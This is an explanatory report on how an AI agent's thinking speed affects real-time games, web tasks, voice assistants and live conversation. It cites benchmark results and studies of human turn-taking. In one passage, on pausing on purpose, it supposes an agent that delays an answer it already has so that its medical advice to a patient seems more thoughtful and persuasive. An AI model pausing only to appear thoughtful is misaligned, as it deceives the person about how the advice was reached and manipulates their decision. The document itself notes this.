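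*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing snake towards food. A model chose to turn left, which would have been correct if the game had paused while it answered. But the answer took 824 milliseconds, and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved down a square, and the left turn took it into a deadly decoy.

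The cost of a delay depends on how often the right answer changes. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, study programs that keep applying a model's latest decision until a new one arrives. In a call centre, for instance, the recorder has to stop while a customer reads out card details, and it keeps running until the model's answer comes through. If a model is always right but takes L seconds to answer, the old decision stays in place for L seconds after every change, so

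share of time with the wrong decision ≈ (number of changes × L) / total time

as long as L is shorter than the gaps between changes. Lin and Wang's scenarios average about 22 changes in two minutes. GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, typically took 2.35 seconds to answer. The formula then gives about 52 wrong seconds out of 120, or 43%. If the whole delay shrank tenfold, the figure would be about 4%.

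The measurements agree fairly well with this. Astra's decisions were right 99.9% of the time with no clock running. With the clock running, the correct decision was in force only 49.5% of the time, averaged over paces from two updates a second to one every eight seconds. Nearly all the loss came from outdated answers. At the slowest pace, the correct decision was in force 87.5% of the time.

Lin and Wang also tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options and writes no text. It answered in 0.23 seconds and was right only 62.4% of the time without a clock, but it lost so little to delay that it finished ahead of Astra, at 58.5%. More speed would hardly help Jev, because most of its errors were wrong choices made in time.

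### Realtime-Bench and its three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how much thinking speed helps. It gives models the same tasks several times and changes only how much time their thinking takes. Of the 50 tasks, 30 are on imitation websites and 20 are in browser games. In one task, the model has to win a live auction without bidding over $3,600, and in another it has to steer a snake to five apples. Every simulated second, a new screenshot becomes available with a list of the things on the screen that the model can click. The model replies with one action, such as a click or a key press.

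Twelve models attempted the tasks on a wall clock, which lets the website or game run for as long as the model really takes. That includes time on the network and in the provider's queue. Six of them also ran on two artificial clocks. The paused clock stops everything until the model has answered. The token clock ignores real time and advances the task according to how much the model writes:

delay in simulated seconds = tokens generated / tokens allowed per simulated second

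The token clock usually allowed 64 tokens per simulated second, slightly more than Claude Opus 5's actual speed of 52.8 tokens per second. In one wall-clock game of Gomoku, where players try to get five pieces in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,501 tokens before its first move, mostly to confirm coordinates it had already worked out. This took 12.52 seconds, which exceeded the 10-second limit, so the model lost without playing a piece. On the token clock, writing that much would have taken 1,501 / 64, or about 23.5 seconds.

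The token allowance acts as a serial speed, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling k. The paused clock represents an agent with unlimited k, whose action takes effect at the moment of the observation it is based on, however long the agent thought. Even this agent gets only one screenshot and one action per simulated second.

Unlimited speed greatly raised success rates. Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, completed 14% of the tasks on the wall clock and 70% on the paused clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 24% to 70%. The table shows success rates at low effort as the time per token falls.

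| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 8% | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4% | 2% | 18% | 22% |

Opus 5 improved with every increase in speed, while Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, got almost all of its gain from a single doubling. Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed, perhaps because it writes little at low effort and was already answering in time. Each task counts for two percentage points, so small dips like GPT-Realtime-2's are probably noise.

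Opus 5 did much worse in real time than its writing speed would suggest. It completed 44% of tasks when the simulated clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens, but averaged only 15% in real time at the same effort. The token clock leaves out network delays, queueing and the time the model takes to read a screenshot, and these delays probably explain most of the difference. Faster writing alone would not shorten them.

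### When extra reasoning costs more than it gains

On the paused clock, all six models did better at high reasoning effort than at low. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58%, and Opus 5 from 62% to 70%. On the wall clock, Sol's score fell from 16% to 8%.

Across three wall-clock runs, all six models did worse on average at high reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live fell from 13.3% to 10.7%, and Sol fell from 18% to 10.7%. Tang and colleagues describe the effect of extra reasoning in real time as mixed because Gemini Live improved from 6% to 8%, but those figures come from a single run of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best wall-clock results but was not included in the clock comparison, scored about 42% with or without high effort. High effort added only 0.65 seconds to its average decision, about half as much as it added to Sol's.

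Results varied more on the token clock. High effort lowered Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%, so whether longer reasoning helps depends on the model as well as the deadline.

Speed helps more when an agent can use the extra thinking. Switching from the wall clock to the paused clock raised Sol's score by 26 points at low effort and 50 at high effort. A faster model could also use a higher effort setting in the same time, so a comparison at one fixed setting understates the benefit of speed.

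### How much speed is enough?

In chess, the first doublings of thinking time usually help most, but when a task has a deadline, the first doublings of thinking speed may achieve almost nothing because the answer still arrives too late.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern using a set of games called Real-Time Reasoning Gym. The player crosses lanes of traffic in Freeway, chases food that disappears after a while in Snake, and makes soup with a scripted partner in Overcooked. Each game advances one step in the time the agent takes to write a set number of tokens. If the agent has not chosen a move by then, the game makes a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

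A planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, thought for as long as it needed, and then produced several moves at once. A reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3 and answered briefly within each step. A third design, AgileThinker, ran both models together. The table shows their average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result obtained.

| Tokens per game step | Relative speed | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
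|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 16,000 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 32,000 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Wen and colleagues report that the performance of an agent that thinks at length falls from 0.92 to 0.05 as time pressure rises. Read in reverse, the same results show the effect of making that agent eight times faster. The first doubling of speed added 0.06 and the second added 0.66, because after the second doubling most plans arrived while they were still useful.

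The reactive agent already answered in time, so a slower game made no difference to it. But with 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy versions of the games to 0.15 on hard ones, where it tended to take the nearest reward and get trapped.

These games run very slowly by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens took over six minutes. Pan and colleagues' version of Snake runs at 1.5 moves a second. To write 32,000 tokens per move at that pace, a model would need to produce 48,000 tokens a second, about 2,300 times DeepSeek's rate in the experiment and 64 times that of OpenAI's Ultrafast service. Newer models may need far fewer tokens to plan a move in Snake, which would lower the speed required.

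Pan and colleagues tested the opposite change by speeding up the games. For the player, doubling a game's speed is the same as halving k. They scored progress from 0 to 100 in six games, including Mario and Tetris, and gave the models written descriptions instead of pictures. Jev, which needed about half a second per answer, averaged 13.5 at normal speed, 10.9 at 1.5 times normal speed, and 6.6 at double speed.

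In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per answer and scored 1.5. With the games paused, however, it averaged 43.9 and beat Jev in five of the six games. It would need a k of about 36 to answer as quickly as Jev, assuming all of its delay shrank in proportion. At that speed, it should outscore Jev because its judgement is better.

In some tasks, answering faster stops helping beyond a certain speed. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models play the fighting game Street Fighter, in which each move takes about 200 milliseconds. The game can't accept moves any faster, so deciding sooner than that gains nothing. The best player was a 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 195 milliseconds. A model half that size answered in 142 milliseconds and did worse.

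Kang and colleagues varied a model's speed by storing its weights less precisely, so the computer had less data to read from memory. This compression does little harm in moderation, but too much ruins the model. In Street Fighter, they played compressed versions of the 3-billion-parameter model against the original. As the time per answer fell from 222 to 200 milliseconds, the win rate rose from 72.5% to 80%. Heavier compression cut the time to 178 milliseconds, but it damaged the model's play so much that the win rate fell to 12.5%.

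They found a similar balance in a simulation of stock trading. A 14-billion-parameter model with its weights at full precision took 1,302 milliseconds to decide and made 17.2% in a day. Halving the precision cut the time to 801 milliseconds, and the return rose to 23.1%. This comparison isolates the effect of speed better than any other in the study, because halving the precision has almost no effect on quality. Slightly more compression cut the time to 713 milliseconds, and the return rose to 26.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model was faster, at 386 to 619 milliseconds, but lost money at every setting.

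The trading result covers one day's prices for two companies, and the simulated exchange gave better prices to whoever answered first. That rule guaranteed some reward for speed without ensuring that the weaker model would lose. Kang and colleagues found that making poor decisions faster could deepen the losses.

### Fast reactions with slow plans

AgileThinker gets some of the benefit of a higher k without making either of its models faster. When the game begins, the planning model receives the state of the board and starts reasoning about the next several moves. It takes as long as it needs while the game continues, and when it finishes one plan, it begins another. Near the end of each game step, the reactive model receives the current board and whatever the planner has written so far, and it must choose one move before the step ends.

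This works because parts of an old analysis often stay true. In one game of Snake, the planner's analysis was based on a board two moves out of date, but it included a warning that taking the nearest piece of food would trap the snake. The reactive model used that warning and the current board to choose a safer piece. On its own, the reactive agent took the nearest food and crashed three steps later.

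AgileThinker scored 0.58 at the highest time pressure, where the planner alone scored 0.05, and 0.50 on the hardest games, where the reactive agent scored 0.15. To test whether this advantage came simply from the extra computation of running two models, Wen and colleagues made the models take turns, so that together they wrote no more than one agent would. The scores changed only a little, from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway, from 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked. In the top speed row of the table, though, the planner alone does slightly better than the pair, so an agent that thinks fast enough may not need a separate reactive model.

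Lin and Wang also paired models, letting a slow model correct a fast one's answers. Their best pair, Astra and the faster Perplexity Decider, had the correct decision in force 69.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for Astra alone and 63.4% for Perplexity Decider alone. They calculated the pair's result from separate recordings of the two models, so it leaves out any slowdown from running both at once. Two other fast models, which were right less than a quarter of the time, made their pairs do worse than the slow model alone, because a quick wrong answer could replace an earlier one that was still correct.

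A slow model can also do its thinking before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failed games, try out other moves in paused copies, and write short instructions, such as keeping an escape route open in Snake. Jev then played new games with the instructions and no further help. After two rounds, its average score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, not far below the 28.3 it gets without instructions when the games are paused. Trying out moves seems to have been essential, because Jev's score did not improve when Sol wrote instructions from the failures alone. The method therefore needs a situation that someone can copy and replay, which is easy to arrange for a game but often impossible elsewhere.

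### Training an agent to watch the clock

Developers train most reasoning models on tasks that don't change while the model thinks, so training has given these models no incentive to learn when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road. Both games kept running while the model thought.

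The researchers changed the usual training in three ways. The model practised in live games, where its own delays hurt its play. New views of the game appeared in the model's text while it was still reasoning, so it could revise a move before making it. Training also began with a slow game, at 1,600 tokens per step, and gradually sped up. In Snake at the fastest pace, 50 tokens per step, ordinary training earned 0.02 of the possible reward. Live games raised this to 0.55, the updates during reasoning raised it further to 0.60, and the gradual speeding up raised it to 0.85. The updates helped more at slower paces, where the model had enough tokens per step to use them.

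Schneider and colleagues then tested the models on a version of Frogger they had not trained on, where the frog has to cross the road and come back. They separated logic errors, in which the model makes a bad move, from real-time errors, in which something hits the frog while the model is still thinking.

| Training | Games won at 400 tokens per step | Games won at 50 | Real-time errors at 50 | Logic errors at 50 |
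|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the game paused | 49.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Live, with a forced answer every step | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Live, with all three changes | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The model with ordinary training made no logic errors at any speed, so all of its losses came from delay. One comparison method forced it to answer at every step, which replaced those losses with bad moves. The model that learned to judge when to stop won 69.3% of games at 50 tokens per step, more than the ordinary model won with eight times as many, so learning to manage time helped more in this game than a k of 8. The study used one small model in two simple games, and the figures might be very different elsewhere.

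### What speed leaves unsolved

Pausing the clock, which amounts to unlimited speed, shows roughly how many failures are due to slowness. At high effort, Opus 5 failed 86% of the Realtime-Bench tasks in real time and 30% with the clock paused, so the pause removed about two thirds of its failures. It removed 61% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures and 54% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. At low effort, where Sol thinks less and loses less time, the pause removed only 31% of its failures. Lin and Wang's results were more extreme. Removing the delay would eliminate practically all of Astra's errors but only about 9% of Jev's.

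Tang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra read the records of attempts that failed on the wall clock and assign one main cause to each. It was able to do this for 2,326 of them. In 19% of these, the model attempting the task was still thinking when the deadline passed. Another 20.6% were unfinished attempts with no clearer cause, including those held up by slow service. Speed would help most with these two groups.

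The remaining failures were mostly mistakes that a fast agent could make too. In 15.8%, the model misused the controls, for instance by clicking in the wrong place. In 13%, it acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted. In a driving game, for example, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, but waited a second and crashed. In 9%, the model missed a change on the screen. For example, after GPT-5.6 Sol closed the bookings for a cancelled cruise, an update reopened them, and the model moved on without noticing even though it had the new screenshot.

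Thinking too long and running out of time account for about 40% of failures, which is less than the results with the clock paused would suggest. One possible explanation is that a faster agent also gets more chances to notice and correct mistakes. The 40% figure also covers all twelve models, including some that were already quick.

Jev was the fastest model in Realtime-Bench, at 0.469 seconds per decision, but it completed only 12% of the tasks. That figure is slightly unfair because it counts the 20 games as failures, and Jev attempted only the web tasks because it can't read screenshots. On the web tasks, it succeeded in 20% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, at about 4 seconds per decision, succeeded in 52.2%. Jev and the two other models without an adjustable reasoning setting almost never failed by thinking too long, but they misjudged whether to act about twice as often as the other models.

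People did better at the games than at the web tasks, the opposite of Astra. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 participants online, and five people attempted each task. People succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best AI agent, but in only 7.3% of attempts at the web tasks. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. The web tasks had detailed rules that people needed time to absorb, even though they could read the instructions without a time limit before starting. Measured by who finished in time, the agents were slower than people at the games but faster at the web tasks.

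Some of the tasks that models failed with the clock paused may have been impossible to do reliably from the screenshots they had. The games redraw the screen 60 times per simulated second, and the model sees one of those frames. If an enemy changes direction just after a screenshot, the model can't know about it for almost a second, and its next action comes too late to dodge. An agent with a k of a million would have 12 days of subjective time to study each screenshot, but it would learn nothing about what happened after it was taken. It could use earlier screenshots to predict the path of a falling Tetris piece, but not the path of an enemy that turns at random.

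More frequent screenshots would help, but each one takes time to process. A slow model that received ten a second would fall behind or have to skip most of them, while a fast one could keep up and revise its action as soon as something changed. Tang and colleagues chose one screenshot a second because developers mostly train and test real-time models at about that rate.

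## What could a faster thinker do in a live conversation?

A conversation goes on whether or not a participant has finished thinking, and people leave little time between turns. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, ranging from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept the silences between turns short. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds, and each language's average was within about 250 milliseconds of that. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how infants learn to take turns, cites a later study of 24 languages in which the average gap was only 59 milliseconds.

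These gaps are too short for a person to think of a reply. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that people need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word. *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue* puts the time for a simple sentence at over 1,500 milliseconds. Listeners must therefore start composing their reply while the other person is still talking. *Timing in Conversation*, a research review, reports that experiments testing this idea have confirmed it.

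Listeners can't just wait for silence either. Some consonants contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to tell that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350 milliseconds. The total is 550 milliseconds, but in the recordings that Levinson and Torreira discuss, 70% to 82% of replies began within 500 milliseconds. People must be predicting when a turn will end, and they sometimes get it wrong. In one example, a listener took "biscuits" for the last word and began to talk just as the speaker added "and cheese".

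### Thinking between turns

The table shows how much thinking fits into a typical gap and into a ten-second turn by the other person. The first two rows use the standard and Ultrafast speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other rows, k is measured relative to a person.

| Speed | In a 200-millisecond gap | During a ten-second turn |
|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens a second | 11 tokens | 540 tokens |
| 750 tokens a second | 150 tokens | 7,500 tokens |
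| k = 10 | 2 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| k = 1,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| k = 1,000,000 | 2.3 days | nearly 4 months |

Eleven tokens are about eight words, which is hardly enough to plan anything, while a hundred and fifty make a short paragraph of reasoning. Most of the agent's thinking time comes while the other person is still talking, so it has to reason about a sentence it has only partly heard.

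A fast agent can wait to hear the whole sentence before it commits to a reply. At ordinary talking speed, a word arrives every 0.4 seconds, so an agent with a k of 1,000 has nearly seven minutes to think about each one. Suppose a friend says, "I'd love to come on Saturday, but my mother is ill." A person who has already prepared a cheerful answer has to abandon it and may stumble. The fast agent can drop its draft at "but", write a new one after "ill", and still reply on time. Like a slower listener, though, it can't tell from the first 200 milliseconds of silence whether the friend has finished, so it also has to predict the end of the turn from grammar and intonation.

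The agent could use the extra time to draft several replies and compare them, or to simulate how the other person would respond to each. It could also check a claim against its notes and correct mistakes before anyone heard them. A ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say, which gives an agent with a k of 1,000 over an hour to reconsider the ending after it has begun to speak.

A fast enough thinker would not say something stupid because it was rushed or distracted. It could consider each sentence from several angles before speaking, and the listener would notice no delay. Looking something up would still take wall-clock time, however. If each web search takes half a second, an agent can do at most 20 in a row during a ten-second turn, and none in the brief gap between turns. Many mistakes also have other causes, such as a missing fact, and an agent that misjudges what a friend wants to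 hear may misjudge it just as badly after an hour of thought.

Eric Jang, then working on AI at the robot company 1X, argued in *Ultra Instinct* (2025) that an assistant with a reaction time of 100 milliseconds would feel very different to talk to. It could notice a listener's brief surprise when it said something wrong, or see that the listener was nodding politely without following the argument, and change course mid-sentence. Reading tone and expression also depends on how often the agent looks and listens. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second supplies only six during a typical gap between turns, however fast the agent thinks.

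### Voice models in 2026

Today's voice models mostly reply more slowly than a person does, and thinking harder slows them further. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* (DeepLearning.AI) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* (The Decoder) gives them for a Google model.

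| Model and reasoning effort | Delay before speaking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 1.12 seconds | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 2.33 seconds | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 0.96 seconds | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 2.98 seconds | 95.9% |

One or two extra seconds of thought removed most of the errors. If the extra delay was all reasoning, and reasoning ran ten times faster, GPT-Realtime-2 would get its high score after about 1.24 seconds and the Google model after about 1.16. So a modest speedup would let the models give good answers almost as quickly as poor ones. But even with infinitely fast reasoning, both models would still have a delay of about a second, twice the 500 milliseconds that the DeepLearning.AI article gives as the upper limit for comfortable live conversation.

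Some of that delay came from deciding when to speak. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI's older voice systems used a small separate model to detect the end of the user's turn. The large model couldn't start until the small one had decided the turn was over. The system cut the user off if the small model guessed too early, and the reply felt sluggish if it guessed too late.

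GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and it stops speaking if the user interrupts. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a test of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking.

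GPT-Live also hands hard questions to a slower model and keeps talking while that model works. This resembles AgileThinker, which paired a quick player with a slow planner and did well in timed games. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that GPT-Live, using GPT-5.5 at high effort, scored 84.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. The background model was also newer and better than the old voice mode's, and it could search, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra thinking time.

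Google has taken a similar approach. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced two voice models in September. The Extended Thinking version narrates its progress while it works through a problem, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026) reports that the model fills the wait with phrases such as "Let me check that..." and scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio. GPT-Realtime-2 uses similar phrases, which can make the delay seem shorter, according to Microsoft's documentation for the model.

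Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model can't hide an arbitrarily slow response by talking, so their team also worked to speed up the background model. For example, the system gives the background model the conversation so far when a call begins, so that it has already read everything by the time a hard question comes up. If the background model needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes 37 seconds at 54 tokens a second and 2.7 seconds at 750. A caller will accept "one moment" for a 2.7-second wait, but 37 seconds is a long time to fill with small talk. OpenAI lists customer support by voice among the uses of its Ultrafast service, for problems that take several steps to solve while the customer is on the line.

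### Thousands of conversations at once

Holding thousands of phone calls at once, with full attention to each caller, takes only parallel capacity, though people who expect a lot from fast minds often list it among the things one could do. A thousand copies of a model can talk to a thousand people without any copy thinking faster than a person. Avoiding errors of haste does take serial speed, because the thinking for one reply has to finish before that reply is due.

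AI companies already do this on a large scale. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI. Developers pay $0.05 a minute for the part of GPT-Live-1 that listens and speaks, so a thousand hour-long calls would cost $3,000, plus the cost of any background model. Uberti and Malkani found that the number of calls a system could handle depended on more than processor speed. Every call stays open and sends audio continuously, and under real traffic a supporting part of the system reached its limit sooner than their tests had predicted. They began measuring capacity as the number of calls the system could sustain with all the audio arriving on time.

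A single very fast mind could also do the job by switching between callers. Turns in conversation last about two seconds, so in each call the other person finishes a turn roughly every four seconds. With 1,000 calls, the agent would have to give 250 replies a second, which leaves 4 milliseconds for each. At k = 1,000, that is four seconds of thought per reply, about what a person gets in a single call. The agent would be using its whole speed advantage to talk to more people, so it couldn't think harder about any of them. It would need a k of a million to give each caller the attention in the table's k = 1,000 row.

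The single mind would have one advantage over the copies. It could immediately use what it learned from one caller, such as an objection that many customers share, with the next caller, while separate copies would have to message each other. Copies are still enough for many purposes, though. A company looking for one buyer among thousands of people gains mainly from the number of calls, because it can give up on anyone who isn't interested.

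### The other person's pace

A faster thinker still has to wait for a person who talks, listens and decides at human speed. At 150 words a minute, a ten-minute conversation contains about 1,500 words between the two sides. An agent with a k of 1,000 gets about a week of subjective time to think during that conversation, but it hears no more words than a slower thinker would.

The agent can get more out of a conversation of the same length by choosing its words more carefully. A yes-or-no answer at best halves the number of possibilities, so 20 perfectly chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million, while poorly chosen questions might eliminate only a few possibilities each. A doctor or technician with hours to choose each question could reach a diagnosis in fewer turns, provided they knew the subject well enough to recognize good questions. The conversation would be more useful,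 though the two people would still exchange about the same number of words each minute.

Moving some of the conversation to a screen could speed it up, because people read about 1.6 times as fast as they talk. GPT-Live can already show cards with weather forecasts or share prices while it speaks. But the person still needs time to understand what they read and decide. If a customer takes eight hours overnight to consider an offer, an agent with a k of 1,000 waits about 11 months of subjective time.

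### What people infer from a quick or slow reply

Replying fast can change how a person feels about a conversation, even when the words are the same. In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022) recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 students, most of whom had never met. After each conversation, the students rated how much they had enjoyed it and watched the recording to rate how connected they had felt at each moment. They felt more connected when the gaps between turns were shorter, and their partner's speed predicted their feelings better than their own speed did. The same pattern appeared within conversations between close friends.

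These recordings can't show whether quick replies help people get on, because people who already get on well may find it easier to predict each other and so reply sooner. To test whether speed matters by itself, Templeton and colleagues edited the gaps in six short clips and played them to 450 listeners. The gaps averaged 279 milliseconds in the original clips, 56 in the shortened versions and 557 in the lengthened ones. Listeners thought the speakers in the shortened versions had enjoyed themselves more and felt more connected. Lengthening the gaps made the speakers seem to enjoy themselves less but had no clear effect on how connected they seemed. The listeners weren't part of the conversations, so the experiment doesn't prove that people feel closer to a partner who replies faster.

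Templeton and colleagues call a quick reply an honest signal, because a gap under 250 milliseconds is too short for people to control consciously. To reply that quickly, a person must have been listening and have predicted how the sentence would end. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* supports this, since people whom observers rated as better listeners also replied faster. A quick reply from a fast machine isn't evidence of listening, because a developer can set the gap to any length, and an agent that has misunderstood everything can still answer after 100 milliseconds. If people judge machines as they judge each other, a fast agent will seem more attentive than it is.

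Slow replies suggest that something is wrong. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals, disagreement and other unwelcome answers, and people learn to expect this. In one recorded phone call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard two seconds of silence, and answered his own question with "Probably not." Even at minimal effort, the voice models in the table above take long enough to sound reluctant by this standard.

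Slow answers can also sound like lies. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports 14 experiments in which 7,565 people judged answers in situations ranging from small talk to police interrogations. The delays in one experiment ranged from zero to ten seconds. People consistently judged slower answers to be less sincere, apparently because they thought the speaker was holding back the truth or inventing something. The effect was weaker when the answer made the speaker look bad, or when people could attribute the delay to mental effort, such as recalling something from long ago. Telling people to ignore the delay reduced the effect but didn't remove it, according to Neuroscience News' *Answer Quickly to Be Believed*.

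So saying "Let me check that" fills the silence and also tells the listener that the delay comes from effort. However, nobody in these studies was talking to an AI, and people who know they are may blame a pause on a bad connection. The right speed also depends on the occasion and on the relationship, as *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports. Templeton and colleagues didn't study negotiations or arguments, and they point out that people in an argument often jump in quickly because they aren't listening.

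### Pausing on purpose

Unlike a slow agent, a fast one can choose whether to pause before it replies. It loses little by waiting, since a one-second pause at k = 1,000 gives it another 17 minutes to improve its answer. It should answer easy questions promptly and pause before answering some others.

Ziano and Wang cite earlier research in which people judged a difficult decision more favorably when it came after a longer delay, but an easy one less favorably. They also cite studies finding that people believe a slower recommendation took more effort, and that they judge someone more harshly for agreeing quickly to a morally doubtful request. So if a patient asks an agent whether to have a risky operation, the agent might be more persuasive if it waited a couple of seconds before answering. A fast agent could pause only for difficult questions like this, while a slow one would also pause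 when asked what day it is.

If the agent had its answer ready and paused only to appear thoughtful, it would mislead the patient about how it reached its advice. A patient who found out would have reason to distrust its other pauses. The agent would have a better reason to wait if it used the two seconds to recheck its answer, though after hours of subjective time the check would rarely change anything.

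Waiting makes more sense when the other person needs the time. According to OpenAI, the language-teaching company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 gave learners longer to think before its tutor responded, and interrupted them almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Those systems relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, so they could interrupt a learner who was still searching for a word. The tutor improved because it was better at judging when to stay quiet. A faster model that still mistook pauses for the end of a turn would only have interrupted sooner.

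## Can a conversation be rehearsed before it happens?

An agent with a high k gets hours of subjective time while the other person is talking, and it could spend them rehearsing the conversation. The agent thinks of several things to say, imagines the ways the other person might reply to each, continues every imagined conversation for a few turns, and scores how it ends. It then says whatever has the best average score. When the real reply arrives, the agent discards the imagined conversations that don't fit it and rehearses again from that point.

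Suppose an agent is about to phone a landlord for a tenant whose boiler has broken. If it asks for a new boiler straight away, it expects a 40% chance of a yes, which it scores at 10 points, and a 60% chance of an angry refusal, which it scores at 0. The average is 4. If it asks for an engineer to inspect the boiler, it expects an 80% chance of a yes, worth 6, and a 20% chance of a refusal, worth 2. The average is 5.2, so it asks for the inspection. To look further ahead, it replaces each of these scores with the result of the same calculation one exchange later:

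value of a situation = the highest total, among the things the agent could say, of (probability of each reply × value of the situation that follows)

### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Suppose the agent considers three things to say at each turn and five plausible replies to each. Each exchange then multiplies the number of possible conversations, or lines, by 15, so four exchanges give 15⁴, or 50,625 lines. The table assumes that each simulated exchange takes 100 tokens and that a beginning shared by several lines is simulated only once. The slower speed in the table is the maximum for OpenAI's Ultrafast service.

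| Exchanges ahead | Lines | Tokens for the whole tree | Time at 750 tokens a second | Time at 750,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 24,000 | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 3,375 | 361,500 | 8 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| 4 | 50,625 | 5.4 million | 2 hours | 7 seconds |
| 6 | 11.4 million | 1.2 billion | 19 days | 27 minutes |

A thousandfold speedup cuts two hours of rehearsal to seven seconds. But if each exchange can go 15 ways, a faster agent given the same two hours can look only about 2.5 exchanges further ahead (log 1,000 / log 15).

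Selective search does better because it doesn't follow every line. In Monte Carlo tree search, a common method, the agent simulates a few lines and then spends most of its later simulations on the options that have done well so far. It still tries the neglected options occasionally, in case their early results were unlucky. The chess engine Komodo looked about 15 half-moves further ahead when it had 256 times as long to think. Each extra half-move therefore multiplied the time by only about 1.45, although a typical position has around 35 legal moves. If rehearsal were that selective, a thousandfold speedup would add about nine exchanges. That is probably too optimistic, because a chess engine can reject a move as soon as it finds one strong answer to it. A landlord may not choose the strongest answer, so the agent has to consider all the likely ones.

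The agent can also sample by playing out 100 random lines of four exchanges for each of its three openings. This would take 120,000 tokens, or under three minutes at 750 tokens a second. That is enough to estimate how often each opening leads to a repair, with a typical sampling error of about five percentage points. Looking eight exchanges ahead would only double the number of tokens. But the agent's later remarks in these lines are ordinary guesses, so an opening that needs a clever follow-up may look worse than it is.

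Parallel copies of the agent can share the work. No line in the four-exchange tree is longer than 400 tokens, which takes about half a second to write at 750 tokens a second. With a copy for every line, the whole tree would take about that long, plus the time to collect the scores. Exhaustive rehearsal therefore depends mainly on how many copies can run at once, and serial speed matters mostly for looking further ahead. Selective search is harder to divide because the agent needs the results of earlier lines to choose the next ones.

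### Systems that plan what to say

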